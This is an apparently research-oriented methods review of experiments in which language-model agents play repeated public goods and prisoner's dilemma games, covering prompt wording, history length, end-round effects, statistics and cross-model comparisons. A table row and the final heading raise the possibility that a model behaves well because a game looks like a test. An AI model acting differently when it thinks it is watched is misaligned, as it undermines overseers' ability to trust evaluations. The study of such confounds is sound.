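With 100 games per condition, the full design needs 1,600 games for one pair of models and one pair of instructions, compared with 400 in Studies 1 and 2 combined. Running it for only the three pairs with matching instructions would take 4,800 games.

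### Games with real copies

In Study 3, Long and Teplica had four copies of the same model play together with the same instructions, so the named prompts were true. The pot was still multiplied by 1.6, so the MPCR was 0.4 instead of 0.8. Each combination of model, instruction and label ran for 50 games. The table shows how contributions changed when the agents were told they were playing copies of themselves.

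| Model | Collective | Neutral | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to almost 2.5 points more | More in the first half of the game | No significant difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Up to 1.5 points more | No significant difference | Less, after a similar first five rounds |
| Qwen3 235B | More in the first five rounds | No significant difference | Up to 2.5 points more |
| GPT-4o | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

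In Study 1, collective agents contributed less when told they were playing themselves. In Study 3, three of the four models contributed more when given the same kind of instruction. Group size, MPCR and wording had all changed between the two studies. Whether the agents were really playing themselves is unlikely to explain the difference, because an agent can't check this in the first round.

A selfish agent could have a reason to contribute when it plays with copies of itself. If it expects three identical models with identical prompts to choose as it does, it can expect to earn 16 points per round by contributing everything and 10 by contributing nothing. The label may therefore change what an agent expects from the others without making it more generous. Giving the model a copy of the saved prompt and asking it to predict the other players' contributions would help distinguish a change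 in expectations from a change in generosity.

A simpler explanation for the difference in Study 3 could be the wording. Unnamed agents again played "against" the others and had "opponents", while named agents played "with" them, and this time the difference is in the direction that competitive language should produce. The prompts also told agents to give a reason before contributing, then allowed only a number in the reply. Every version contained this contradiction, so it shouldn't bias the comparison, but it makes it hard to classify Study 3 as a game with or without reasoning.

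### How much history to show

*The Memory Curse* varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80, in four games. It tested seven models, and each group consisted of copies of one model. The table shows how often the models contributed in the three-player public goods game. The last two columns come from games in which the models gave only their decision.

| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds | No history, no reasoning | 80 rounds, no reasoning |
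|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 34% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% | 0% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% | 16% | 14% |

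When models reasoned before choosing, showing them a little history raised contributions in every case. Agents that can't see earlier rounds can't reward or punish what others did, and most of them kept their point. Extending the history from two rounds to 80 lowered contributions in five of the seven models. Each figure comes from only three runs, and results for Llama 4 Scout with 80 rounds of history varied widely, but the declines in the two GPT-OSS models are far larger than the variation between their runs.

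The content of the history probably matters more than its length. In a related two-player trust game, researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. The longer prompt alone therefore didn't cause the drop in cooperation, though agents would be expected to cooperate more after reading about 78 rounds of cooperation.

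In the public goods game, the researchers also mixed short-memory agents, which saw two rounds, with long-memory agents, which saw 80. Adding long-memory agents lowered the group's earnings. When one short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent played with two long-memory agents, it contributed 33 percentage points more often than they did. All three were in the same game, so the difference comes from how many rounds each could see.

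This creates a problem for experiments on endings. If every prompt includes the full history, that history grows from nothing in round one to nine rounds in round ten, so it is longest just as the game is about to end. A model that becomes less cooperative as it sees more history could seem to be reacting to the ending. Showing only the last three rounds keeps the amount of history constant from round four onwards. Researchers have to show the same amount of history in games with known and hidden endings.

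### Cues that look neutral

An agent's history can imply a goal that the prompt doesn't state. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, each agent's history included a line such as "Rank: 2", which suggests a contest even though the rules don't reward a high rank.

If the rank reflects earnings, an agent that tries only to improve its rank will never contribute. Everyone gets the same return from a contributed token, but only the contributor gives it up, so each token contributed puts the contributor one token further behind everyone else. This is true whatever the multiplication factor r, even if r is above N.

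Sanctions make the problem worse because an agent pursuing rank would have a reason to punish even full contributors. In this experiment, an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player, gaining 2 tokens relative to that player. The experiment had no version without the rank, so the rank's effect is unknown.

Feedback can push agents in the same direction. In MoralSim, an agent that contributed 93 while its partner contributed nothing saw the message "You paid 46.5 more than you received". The statement is accurate, but it draws attention to the loss. A list of contributions and payoffs would give the same information without the comparison.

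A role can also suggest goals. Two of MoralSim's moral contexts made the agent the CEO of a company with a competitor, and a model may associate that role with pursuing profit. Teo's prompts use the label "Participant P1", which has fewer associations.

### Asking for reasoning

In *The Memory Curse*, asking models to reason before deciding lowered contributions in some cases, raised them in others, and sometimes had no effect. With no history, Llama 3.3 contributed in every round when it gave only its decision and in 3% of rounds when it reasoned first. With 80 rounds of history, reasoning made no difference to Llama's contributions, but it cut Mistral's from 100% to 50%. Gemma never contributed without reasoning and contributed 53% of the time with it.

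The paper concludes that reasoning often worsens the harm done by a long history. In the public goods game, this is true of Llama 4 Scout and Mistral but clearly not of Gemma. The results for three rounds of history also need checking, because the researchers may have mixed up the conditions with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79% of the time when it saw three rounds but never when it saw two or five. Mistral contributed 75% of the time when it saw three rounds and about 100% when it saw two or five. Both three-round rates are close to the 71% that each model reached with reasoning.

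Asking a model to reason in the prompt is different from training it to reason before it answers. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, models trained to reason contributed 5 to 13 of their 20 tokens on average, while the others contributed 14 to 19. But every agent had to justify its decision in writing, so this comparison between models can't show how asking for reasoning affects contributions.

In that study, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, averaging 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Few choices at the high setting were near that average, since 66% were at least 15 tokens and 30% were 5 or fewer. Researchers should therefore report the reasoning setting and whether the prompt asked for an explanation.

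### How wording could change an end-round effect

If a word lowers contributions equally under known and hidden endings, the difference between the endings stays the same. Wording is a more serious problem when it changes how agents respond to the ending.

Calling the task a "public goods game" could make agents respond more strongly to a known last round. Textbooks and papers that use the term often explain backward induction or report that contributions fall towards the end. A model trained on such text might follow the textbook and contribute little when the prompt contains both the term and a known last round. Suppose agents in a "decision task" contribute 10 tokens in round ten when the ending is hidden and 8 when it is known. In a "public goods game", they contribute 8 when it is hidden and 2 when it is known. The name has lowered contributions in both cases and tripled the effect of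 knowing the ending, from 2 tokens to 6.

An instruction to maximise total reward could have a similar effect, because it supplies the selfish motive that backward induction assumes. It might also raise early contributions by directing the agent's attention to future rounds. Together, these effects would make contributions fall more steeply over the game.

Long and Teplica provide some evidence on these possibilities, since all their games had a known ending. In Study 2, Llama 4 stopped cooperating in the last round regardless of its instructions. None of the prompts used the term "public goods game", and some told the model to prioritise mutual benefit, so it stopped cooperating at the end even without the academic name or a selfish goal.

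Qwen3 defected in the last round in Study 1 but not in Study 2. Reminding it every round that there would be 20 rounds may have made the ending more prominent, or reasoning may have led it to account for there being no later round. The studies differ in the same three ways, so the cause is again unclear. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's last-round behaviour can depend on the prompt even when the payoffs and number of rounds stay the same.

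These games can't show whether the effect of wording depends on what agents know about the game's length, because every prompt announced 20 rounds. *The Memory Curse* always used a 99% chance of another round, and the MoralSim prompts described a process that repeats every month but didn't give its length. *FAIRGAME* varied both the agents' personalities and what they knew about the length, but its results are contradictory and can't answer the question. A direct test would run every combination of two names ("public goods game" or "decision task"), two goal conditions (no goal or the agent's own total) and two endings (known or hidden).

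### A procedure for testing the wording

A good starting point is a plain baseline prompt that calls the game a "decision task", refers to "the other participants" and gives the rules without a role, a ranking or advice. The baseline needs at least three paraphrases that contain the same facts. Comparing the prompts line by line before running any games can reveal differences in goals, competitive language and information about the ending. A model that rephrases a prompt can easily change "with" to "against", as Long and Teplica's prompts show.

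It helps to run every paraphrase with both the known and the hidden ending. Four wordings, two endings and 40 groups per combination make 320 games, or 12,800 decisions if four players play ten rounds. If the end-round effect is similar in all four wordings, it probably doesn't depend on a particular phrase.

Researchers should then change one feature of the baseline at a time, such as the name, the goal, the identity label, the length of the history or the request for reasoning, and test each change with both endings. They should run all combinations of any two features that might affect each other, as reasoning and history did for Llama 3.3. They also have to repeat the tests for each model, since Teo found that the effect of framing varied with model size.

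Researchers should publish their exact prompts and report the end-round effect for each wording as well as the average. If contributions fall by 8 tokens under one wording and not at all under the other three, the average fall is 2 tokens, which doesn't match the result for any of the four wordings.

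## Running the games and measuring the end-round effect

Comparing known and hidden endings takes a complete set of conditions and a measure that separates the change at the end from ordinary decay.

### A complete design

Four copies of one model play together with an MPCR of 0.4 and a fresh endowment every round. The researcher varies three things.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Ending, as stated in round seven | "This is round 7 of 10." |
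| | "This is round 7. We will not announce the last round in advance." |
| | "This is round 7. After every round there is a 90% chance of another." |
| Endowment per round | 20 tokens or 80 tokens |
| Name of the task | "decision task" or "public goods game" |

Running every combination gives 12 conditions. The group size, the MPCR and the smaller endowment match those in the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, so that the results can be compared with human data.

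Agents in the simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues contributed a larger share when they had more money, so the larger endowment may leave contributions more room to fall at the end. It also helps detect agents that copy numbers from the prompt, since a copied contribution of 10 is half of an endowment of 20 but only an eighth of 80. Comparing the two names tests whether the academic term strengthens the response to a known ending.

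The model version, temperature, reasoning setting and rules stay the same in all 12 conditions. Every prompt includes the round number and the history of the last three rounds, and none includes a goal. Companies can update the models they host, so it's safer to run the conditions in random order over the same few days than one after another.

Games with a withheld horizon run for 13 rounds to reveal whether agents guess that the game lasts ten, but the main comparison uses only the first ten rounds. Each condition with a known or withheld horizon has 24 groups. Each random-stopping condition needs 62 groups, because only about 24 of them will reach round ten. The whole experiment takes 440 games and about 19,000 decisions.

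### The end-round effect as a difference of differences

The measure starts with the games that have a known ending. The researcher fits a straight line to contributions in the earlier rounds, extends it to round ten and subtracts this prediction from what the agents actually contributed. The same calculation for the hidden-ending games shows how far contributions depart from their trend when nobody knows that the game is ending. Subtracting the hidden result from the known result gives the end-round effect:

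end-round effect = (known observed − known predicted) − (hidden observed − hidden predicted)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Ending | Predicted in round 10 | Observed in round 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 7.5 | 3.0 | −4.5 |
| Hidden | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

The end-round effect is −4.5 − (−0.5) = −4 tokens. The direct difference between the two observed contributions is −4.5 tokens, but this includes the half token by which the known-ending groups were already heading lower.

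The human data of Anderson and colleagues allow a similar calculation. Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others knew they would play 11. A line through the first five rounds predicts round-six contributions of 2.01 tokens for the six-round groups and 2.16 for the 11-round groups. They contributed 1.08 and 2.07, respectively. Subtracting the 11-round groups' gap between actual and predicted contributions from the six-round groups' gap gives an effect of about −0.83 tokens, or 17% of the five-token endowment. The 11-round groups also knew when their game would end, but in round six the end was five rounds away.

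A hidden ending is an imperfect baseline because players may guess which round is the last. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played prisoner's dilemmas against robot opponents, reports that some participants may have been "sniping", or defecting in the round they guessed would be the last. People with higher scores on a cognitive test were more likely to do this. Anderson and colleagues saw a dip in round five of their randomly ending games and suggest that players may have expected about six rounds, the average length. If agents with a hidden ending withdraw in round ten because they guess it is the last, the measure understates the effect of knowing when the game ends.

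### Curved trends, early withdrawal and limits

Contributions rarely follow a straight line. Suppose they are 12, 9, 7, 5.5, 4.5, 4 and 3.7 tokens in the first seven rounds and have levelled off at 3.3 by round ten. A line fitted to those seven rounds predicts −1.5 tokens in round ten, but contributions can't be negative. If contributions follow this curve under both endings, the prediction is off by 4.8 tokens in each, and the errors cancel when one condition is subtracted from the other. The measure gives the same answer as fitting one line to the gap between the two conditions, so only that gap has to change roughly linearly.

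A researcher can check this by calculating the measure as if round six or seven were the last. The result should be close to zero, because the real ending is still some way off. A large value would mean that the two conditions were already following different curves.

Agents may also start contributing less before the last round, which lowers the trend and hides part of the end-round effect. In the 11-round games of Anderson and colleagues, a line fitted to the first ten rounds predicts a contribution of 1.16 tokens in round 11, but players contributed 0.48, a shortfall of 0.68. A line fitted to only the first seven rounds predicts 1.66, which raises the shortfall to 1.17. Contributions were also significantly lower from round eight onwards in their regression, which accounts for what players and their groups contributed in the previous round.

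For a ten-round game, fitting the line to rounds one to seven and reporting rounds eight, nine and ten separately would capture early withdrawal. The longer extrapolation makes the estimate less precise. If the random errors are independent across rounds and have the same variance, the standard error of the round-ten effect is about 26% larger than with a line fitted to rounds one to nine. Researchers should choose which rounds to fit before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily pick the line that gives the larger effect.

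Because contributions must stay between 0 and 20 tokens, the possible size of the last-round shortfall depends on the predicted contribution. A group predicted to contribute 2 tokens in round ten can fall short by at most 2, whereas a group predicted to contribute 12 can fall short by 12. For a similar reason, Teo divided the decline over the rounds by the first-round contribution. The researcher can divide the last-round shortfall by the predicted contribution. In the invented example, the known-ending groups contributed 60% less than predicted. This percentage becomes unreliable when the prediction is close to zero, so the researcher should report it alongside the effect in tokens.

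A group that has reached the contribution limit can appear to cut its contributions when it hasn't. If contributions rise by one token per round from 14 to 20 over seven rounds, the trend line predicts 23 in round ten. A group that keeps contributing all 20 tokens then appears to have fallen by 3. If this happens only when the ending is hidden, subtracting the false fall conceals up to 3 tokens of a real end-round effect. Keeping predictions between 0 and 20 removes this error. Readers also need to know how many agents were contributing nothing or everything just before the end.

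### Why the group is the independent unit

When one agent cuts its contribution in round four, the other three see the result and may cut theirs in round five. Decisions within a group are therefore more alike than decisions from different groups. The within-group correlation ρ measures this resemblance, and ranges from 0 if decisions in a group are no more alike than decisions from different groups to 1 if all decisions in a group are the same.

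For an average contribution based on n decisions, with m decisions per group, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A condition with 24 groups has 960 decisions, 40 from each group. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 960/20.5, or about 47. A standard error calculated as if all 960 decisions were independent would be about 4.5 times too small.

Longer games do little to increase the effective sample. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 would give 1,920 decisions but still an effective sample of about 47, whereas doubling the number of groups would raise it to 94. The formula assumes that any two decisions in a group are equally alike, although decisions in neighbouring rounds are probably more alike than those in distant ones.

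The easiest way to respect this structure is to calculate each group's average round-ten contribution minus its predicted value, then compare these differences between the two endings. Huynh and colleagues treated the game as the unit of analysis in their collective-risk experiment and used permutation tests over whole games. For a study of endings, such a test would shuffle the labels "known" and "hidden" among the games many times and count how often the shuffled labels produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

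If results for individual groups have a standard deviation of 5 tokens and each ending has 24 groups, the standard error of the end-round effect is about 1.4 tokens. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 tokens, but would often miss an effect of 2 tokens.

After converting the 80-token results to the 20-token scale, the researcher can combine the two endowments and two names. This gives 96 groups per ending and lowers the smallest detectable end-round effect to about 2 tokens. To show that the name changes the effect, the experiment would need a larger difference, because it could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 4 tokens between the effects under "decision task" and "public goods game".

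If agents move between groups, even the groups are not independent, and the independent unit is the whole pool of agents that can meet. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) had people change partners between games, so they clustered their standard errors by session. Pechon-Elkins and Chun treated each round as an independent draw in their estimation, but their corrected version calculates uncertainty by resampling clusters of related decisions.

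### Copies of one model and scripted partners

Twenty-four groups of one model contain 96 samples from the same source, whereas the same number of student groups would contain 96 different people. More groups give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that prompt at that temperature, but they provide no information about other models or wordings. Teo found that copies of a model cluster around a single level of contribution and that a higher temperature only widens the cluster.

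At very low temperatures, 24 games may be nearly the same game repeated. Spreading them over four paraphrases adds some variation, but if almost all of it comes from the wording, the experiment has closer to four independent observations than 24. Resampling ten identical games gives an interval of zero width, but Huynh and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that the model is deterministic. If every game ends the same way, the 95% upper bound on the rate of other outcomes is still 26% for ten games and 12% for 24.

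Copies that all contribute 10 tokens every round may be matching one another or following a fixed rule. Researchers can tell which by pairing a copy with scripted partners, simple programs that contribute according to a rule.

Huynh and colleagues placed one model at a time with five scripted players that always contributed 0, always 2 or always 4 units, or copied the group average. When the scripted players contributed a fixed amount, that amount accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions by four of the five models. The models had shown little sign of responding to their partners in groups made up only of copies of the same model.

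A study of endings could pair the agent with three scripted partners who contribute 10 tokens in every round, including the last. If the agent then contributed less in round ten, it could not be reacting to falling contributions by the others. It might still expect its partners to withdraw, so a second version should tell the agent that they will contribute 10 tokens whatever happens. If the agent still contributes less only when it knows that round ten is the last, its expectations of the others can't explain the fall. Scripted partners also simplify the statistics, because each game contains only one agent being studied.

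### When few games reach the last round

Under random stopping, 39% of games reach round ten at δ = 0.9 and 13% at δ = 0.8. Observing 24 groups in that round therefore takes about 62 games at δ = 0.9 and about 179 at δ = 0.8.

Researchers should calculate the trend and the round-ten contribution from the same groups. Otherwise the early rounds include many groups that are absent later, and chance differences between those groups and the remaining ones can look like a change in behaviour. In Anderson and colleagues' randomly ending games, a line fitted to the first seven rounds predicts a contribution of 1.7 tokens in round 11 if it includes every group, but 1.9 if it includes only the five groups that lasted at least eight rounds.

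Researchers can make conditions comparable by drawing the game lengths in advance and reusing them. Fréchette and Yuksel saved the sequence of game lengths from each session with ordinary random stopping, then used the same sequences to test other methods. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, analysed 103 sessions of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with human players and found that cooperation depended on the lengths drawn. When more than two thirds of the early games reached at least the median length expected from δ, first-round cooperation in later games was about 46%, compared with 32% otherwise. Yet most experiments use no more than ten different sequences of lengths per condition.

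Models that start every game with a fresh prompt avoid this problem, but using the same game lengths for every model and wording still gives each the same number of groups in each round. If the prompt includes earlier games, using the same lengths is essential.

In block random termination, players play in fixed blocks and learn only after each block whether the game had already ended, which avoids losing the late rounds. Fréchette and Yuksel tested this method with people, using blocks of four rounds and a δ of 0.75. When cooperation was an equilibrium, 61% of participants cooperated in the first round, compared with 75% under ordinary random stopping. When the payoffs ruled out mutual cooperation in equilibrium, 18% cooperated, compared with 20%. Participants playing in blocks therefore still responded to incentives but cooperated less. *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?* (2021) found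 similar behaviour across three ways of running an indefinite game, so blocks may not lower cooperation in every setting.

Cooperation also rose slightly at the start of each new block. This restart effect had disappeared by the twelfth game, but it might never disappear in models that start every game with a fresh prompt. Blocks of 13 rounds would keep the block boundary away from the round where the researcher is looking for an end-round effect, whereas blocks of ten would put it there.

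Playing in blocks saves more rounds when δ is lower. At δ = 0.9, getting 24 groups to round ten takes about 420 rounds of play with blocks of 13 and 620 with ordinary random stopping. At δ = 0.8, it takes about 330 rounds with blocks and 900 without. For the design here, with δ = 0.9, running the extra games is probably better than using a more complicated prompt.

### The strategy method

If an agent contributes less in round ten, it may have become less willing to contribute, or it may expect the others to contribute less. The strategy method helps separate these explanations. The agent states how much it would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, as students in Zurich did by filling in tables.

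Teo used 11 averages, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and asked about each one 20 times. His prompt for an average of 12 began, "Suppose the other 3 participants each place 12 tokens in the pot this round." He sent each question as a separate request, whereas a person usually fills in the whole table at once and may try to keep the answers consistent.

Teo's questions included no game history and did not identify the last round. To study the ending, a researcher could add the questions to copies of the saved prompts from round ten, under both known and hidden endings. Suppose an agent with a hidden ending would contribute 8 tokens if the others averaged 10. If it would contribute only 3 with the same average when it knows the round is the last, its willingness to contribute has fallen. If it would still contribute 8 but contributes 3 in the actual game, it probably expects the others to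 contribute less. Asking another copy to predict the others' contributions, with a prompt like the one in Teo's appendix, would test this directly.

The answers are hypothetical, and agents may behave differently in actual play. Fréchette and Yuksel cite an experiment by Brandts and Charness in which people made similar choices under the strategy method and in ordinary play, but it covered only two one-shot games. Wording the questions in terms of averages may also matter, because three partners who contribute 12 each have the same average as partners who contribute 20, 16 and 0, but only the second group contains a free-rider.

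### Judging a published study

These questions help a reader decide how much weight to give a reported end-round effect:

- Does the program end the game as the prompt describes? If not, does the study compare the results with a prediction that fits what the agents knew?
- Is there a hidden-ending condition, and does the study compare the same rounds in both conditions?
- Does the study report contributions for each round? A 4-token fall in round ten lowers a ten-round average by only 0.4 tokens.
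- Which rounds determine the trend, and did the researchers choose them before seeing the results?
- How many agents were already contributing nothing or everything before the end?
- Do the standard errors treat groups or individual decisions as independent?
- Under random stopping, how many groups reached the last round analysed, and does the trend come from the same groups?
- How many replies were invalid in each round and condition, and what did the parser do with them?
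- Could the fall be a reaction to other agents' contributions? Did the researchers use scripted partners or the strategy method to check?
- How many models and wordings did the researchers test, and at what temperature?
- Can readers inspect the exact prompts, raw replies and code?

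## What a contribution rate says about a model

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens in one experiment but cooperated in only 20% of rounds in another. Both experiments used the same temperature, and neither included instructions to be generous or selfish. Readers would probably call the model cooperative if they knew only the first result and selfish if they knew only the second.

Calling a model cooperative implies that it gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the group, and that it would do so in other settings. A high contribution rate is weak evidence for either claim. The model may be contributing so that others will contribute in later rounds. A final one-shot game, such as Hu and colleagues' round 11, removes that motive. The table gives four other explanations.

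| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstands the payoffs | Ask which contribution earns it the most, and vary the MPCR from zero to above 1 | Wrong answers, and contributions that ignore the MPCR |
| It copies what others did | Pair it with scripted partners, and look separately at round one | Contributions that follow the partners, whatever they are |
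| It recognises a textbook game | Keep the familiar description but change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong | The textbook answer, despite a correct account of the payoffs |
| It behaves well because the game looks like a test | Put the same choice inside ordinary work, with and without a notice that it is a test | Higher contributions with the notice |

Some of these reasons can also explain low contributions. For example, a model might keep its tokens because it has learned that free-riding is the correct answer to a public goods question.

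### Seven agents and a choice of group

Llama's 94% comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, one with sanctions and one without. Both groups played a public goods game with 20 tokens per agent and a multiplication factor of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, each agent then received another 20 tokens, which it could keep or spend on the other members. Each token spent either added 1 to another agent's payoff or took 3 away.

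Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. The program changed the agents' identification numbers every round, so no agent could follow another's behaviour over time.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions of 15 or more | Decisions of 5 or fewer | Joined the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 100% |
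| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 28% |

The top four models had no special training in reasoning, and the paper concludes that models with such training tend to free-ride. But o3-mini at low and medium settings mostly contributed around half its tokens and rarely free-rode. The average for o1-preview is misleading because about 95% of its contributions were either at least 15 tokens or at most 5.

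Most models played five separate games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting played only one each because of the cost, so the figures for each come from a single group. That leaves o1-mini as the only model that free-rode in most decisions across several games. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other features of OpenAI's training.

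The choice of group also changed the incentives. Llama's agents almost always played in a group of seven, with an MPCR of 0.23. If o1-mini's agents split according to their average rate, about two joined the group with sanctions and five joined the other, for MPCRs of 0.80 and 0.32. So o1-mini's agents contributed less even though they lost less on each token they contributed. But Llama's agents could expect rewards. An agent that contributed all 20 tokens lost 15.4 before rewards, and the other six had 120 tokens between them to reward it with.

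High contributions didn't guarantee high earnings. GPT-4o's agents earned the most, 48.1 tokens per round. Llama's agents earned 46.8, although their contributions alone would have produced 51.2. Punishment probably explains Llama's shortfall, because each punishment removed a total of 4 tokens from the two agents involved, while a reward only moved a token from one to the other.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama and o1-mini, running one game for each change in conditions. The table shows contributions as a share of the endowment.

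| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 27% |
| Multiplication factor of 1.2 | 94% | 20% |
| Multiplication factor of 2.5 | 94% | 7% |
| Weaker punishment | 94% | 31% |
| More expensive punishment | 92% | 17% |
| Endowment of 10 | 95% | 50% |
| Endowment of 40 | 86% | 15% |

Llama contributed much more than o1-mini in every condition, as the paper emphasises. But o1-mini's rate ranged from 7% to 50%, and we can't tell from single games how much of that range was chance. The checks also leave out the other reasoning models.

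All the games ran between 1 January and 10 March 2025, on models released by that January. The results are evidence about an early generation of reasoning models, and newer models may behave differently.

### Kindness or confusion

Economists have argued for decades about whether people contribute because they are generous or because they misunderstand the game. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), Andreoni paid some participants according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Contributing lowered a player's rank, and one player could rise only if another fell, so contributions could not make the group better off. He compared these games with ordinary ones and estimated that about three quarters of participants were cooperative, and that about half of those were confused about the incentives.

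In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. The players fell into the same types as in games with other people, including conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income contributed more, and standard comprehension questions didn't guarantee understanding. These results seriously challenge the contribution tables that Fischbacher and Gächter used, because a student who matches the others' contributions may wrongly believe that matching earns more money.

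Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave participants more training and asked directly which choice would earn them the most. These participants contributed more with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. The amount of confusion seems to depend partly on how well the experimenter explains the game. None of these estimates applies to language models, but the methods are easy to reuse. For example, a prompt could state that the other three accounts belong to scripts whose earnings the program will delete. If a model still contributes as much, concern for the others' earnings doesn't explain its contributions.

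Some of Llama's behaviour is consistent with confusion. In a group of seven, raising the multiplication factor from 1.2 to 2.5 doubled the return on a token from 0.17 to 0.36, but Llama's contributions stayed at 94%. They had little room to rise but could have been lower at the lower return. A model that aimed only to maximise the group's total payoff might also contribute everything at both returns, so this result alone doesn't distinguish confusion from that aim.

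The agents' written reasons, which *Corrupted by Reasoning* had GPT-4o classify, are more suggestive. Among the four models that cooperated most, 84.5% of explanations for contributions gave maximising payoffs as a reason, often alongside arguments for cooperation. One Llama agent wrote that contributing 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The claim about its own payoff is wrong if we ignore sanctions and later rounds, because each token contributed reduced that payoff by 0.77. But the agent also hoped for rewards, which could have covered the loss. Removing the group with sanctions would show whether the agent had made a mistake or was counting on rewards.

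### Partners, last rounds and companies

Llama's 20% comes from a much larger benchmark. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three four-player public goods games. Average cooperation across these ten ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

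Every prompt stated the number of rounds, so these rates all come from games with a known ending. The table shows how much the last round affects the rates. The averages for rounds one to nine are calculated from the published rates for each round.

| Model | All ten rounds | Rounds 1–9 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 73.1% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 73.1% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
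| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 62.5% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 59.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 39.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Contributing nothing in round ten can lower a model's ten-round average by at most 10 percentage points, so last-round defection explains little of the range across all 25 models. It matters more in close comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 is 15 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro over ten rounds, but 11 points ahead over the first nine. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same ten-round average, yet they differ by 25 points in the last round.

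Results on this benchmark are mixed as to whether frontier models defect in the last round, though Teo cited it as evidence that they do. The two newest Gemini Pro models and GPT-4.1 defected, while three of the four largest Claude models still cooperated more than half the time. Affonso suggests that these Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that they may not apply backward induction to the choice.

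Copying is a bigger problem for the overall ranking. The nine frontier models played only against programs with fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and played each combination once. The 16 cheaper models also played against one another and against copies of themselves, usually five times per combination. A model that returns cooperation will score higher with more cooperative partners, even if its own strategy stays the same.

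Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5% after its partner had defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 69% and 5%. But Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds and Haiku's in only 50%. If Haiku's partners had also cooperated in 72% and Haiku had responded at the same rates, its cooperation after round one would have risen from 37% to 51%, and the gap between the two models would have shrunk from 32 points to 17. This calculation may overcorrect, because some partners cooperated more with Opus in response to its own cooperation.

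First-round choices can't be copied from partners, because no one has moved yet. All four frontier Claude models cooperated in every first round, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63% and GPT-5 Nano in 2%. Partners therefore don't explain all of the differences between models, although a first-round contribution can still be strategic.

In Affonso's study, Llama 3.3 cooperated less often after its partner had cooperated (14% of rounds) than after its partner had defected (22%). In Pal and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the same model cooperated every time. The difference may come from how Affonso's program labelled the options. It used pairs of neutral letters, and his supplement gives an example in which cooperation is option J in one round and option F in the next. If the program did switch the letters during a game, a model that relied on them to read its history would often have misread it.

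Affonso concludes that a model's company predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation. He supports this with averages and ranges but no formal test. By calculation from his published rates, the company accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models. Randomly assigning the seven company labels would account for about 25% on average. Dividing the models into the nine frontier models and the 16 cheaper ones accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% expected by chance. However, the two groups also had different kinds of partners, so this division doesn't isolate the effect of size.

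Cooperation rates also vary widely among models from the same company. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Knowing only that an agent runs on an OpenAI model is therefore little help in predicting how often it will cooperate.

### Recognising the game or the test

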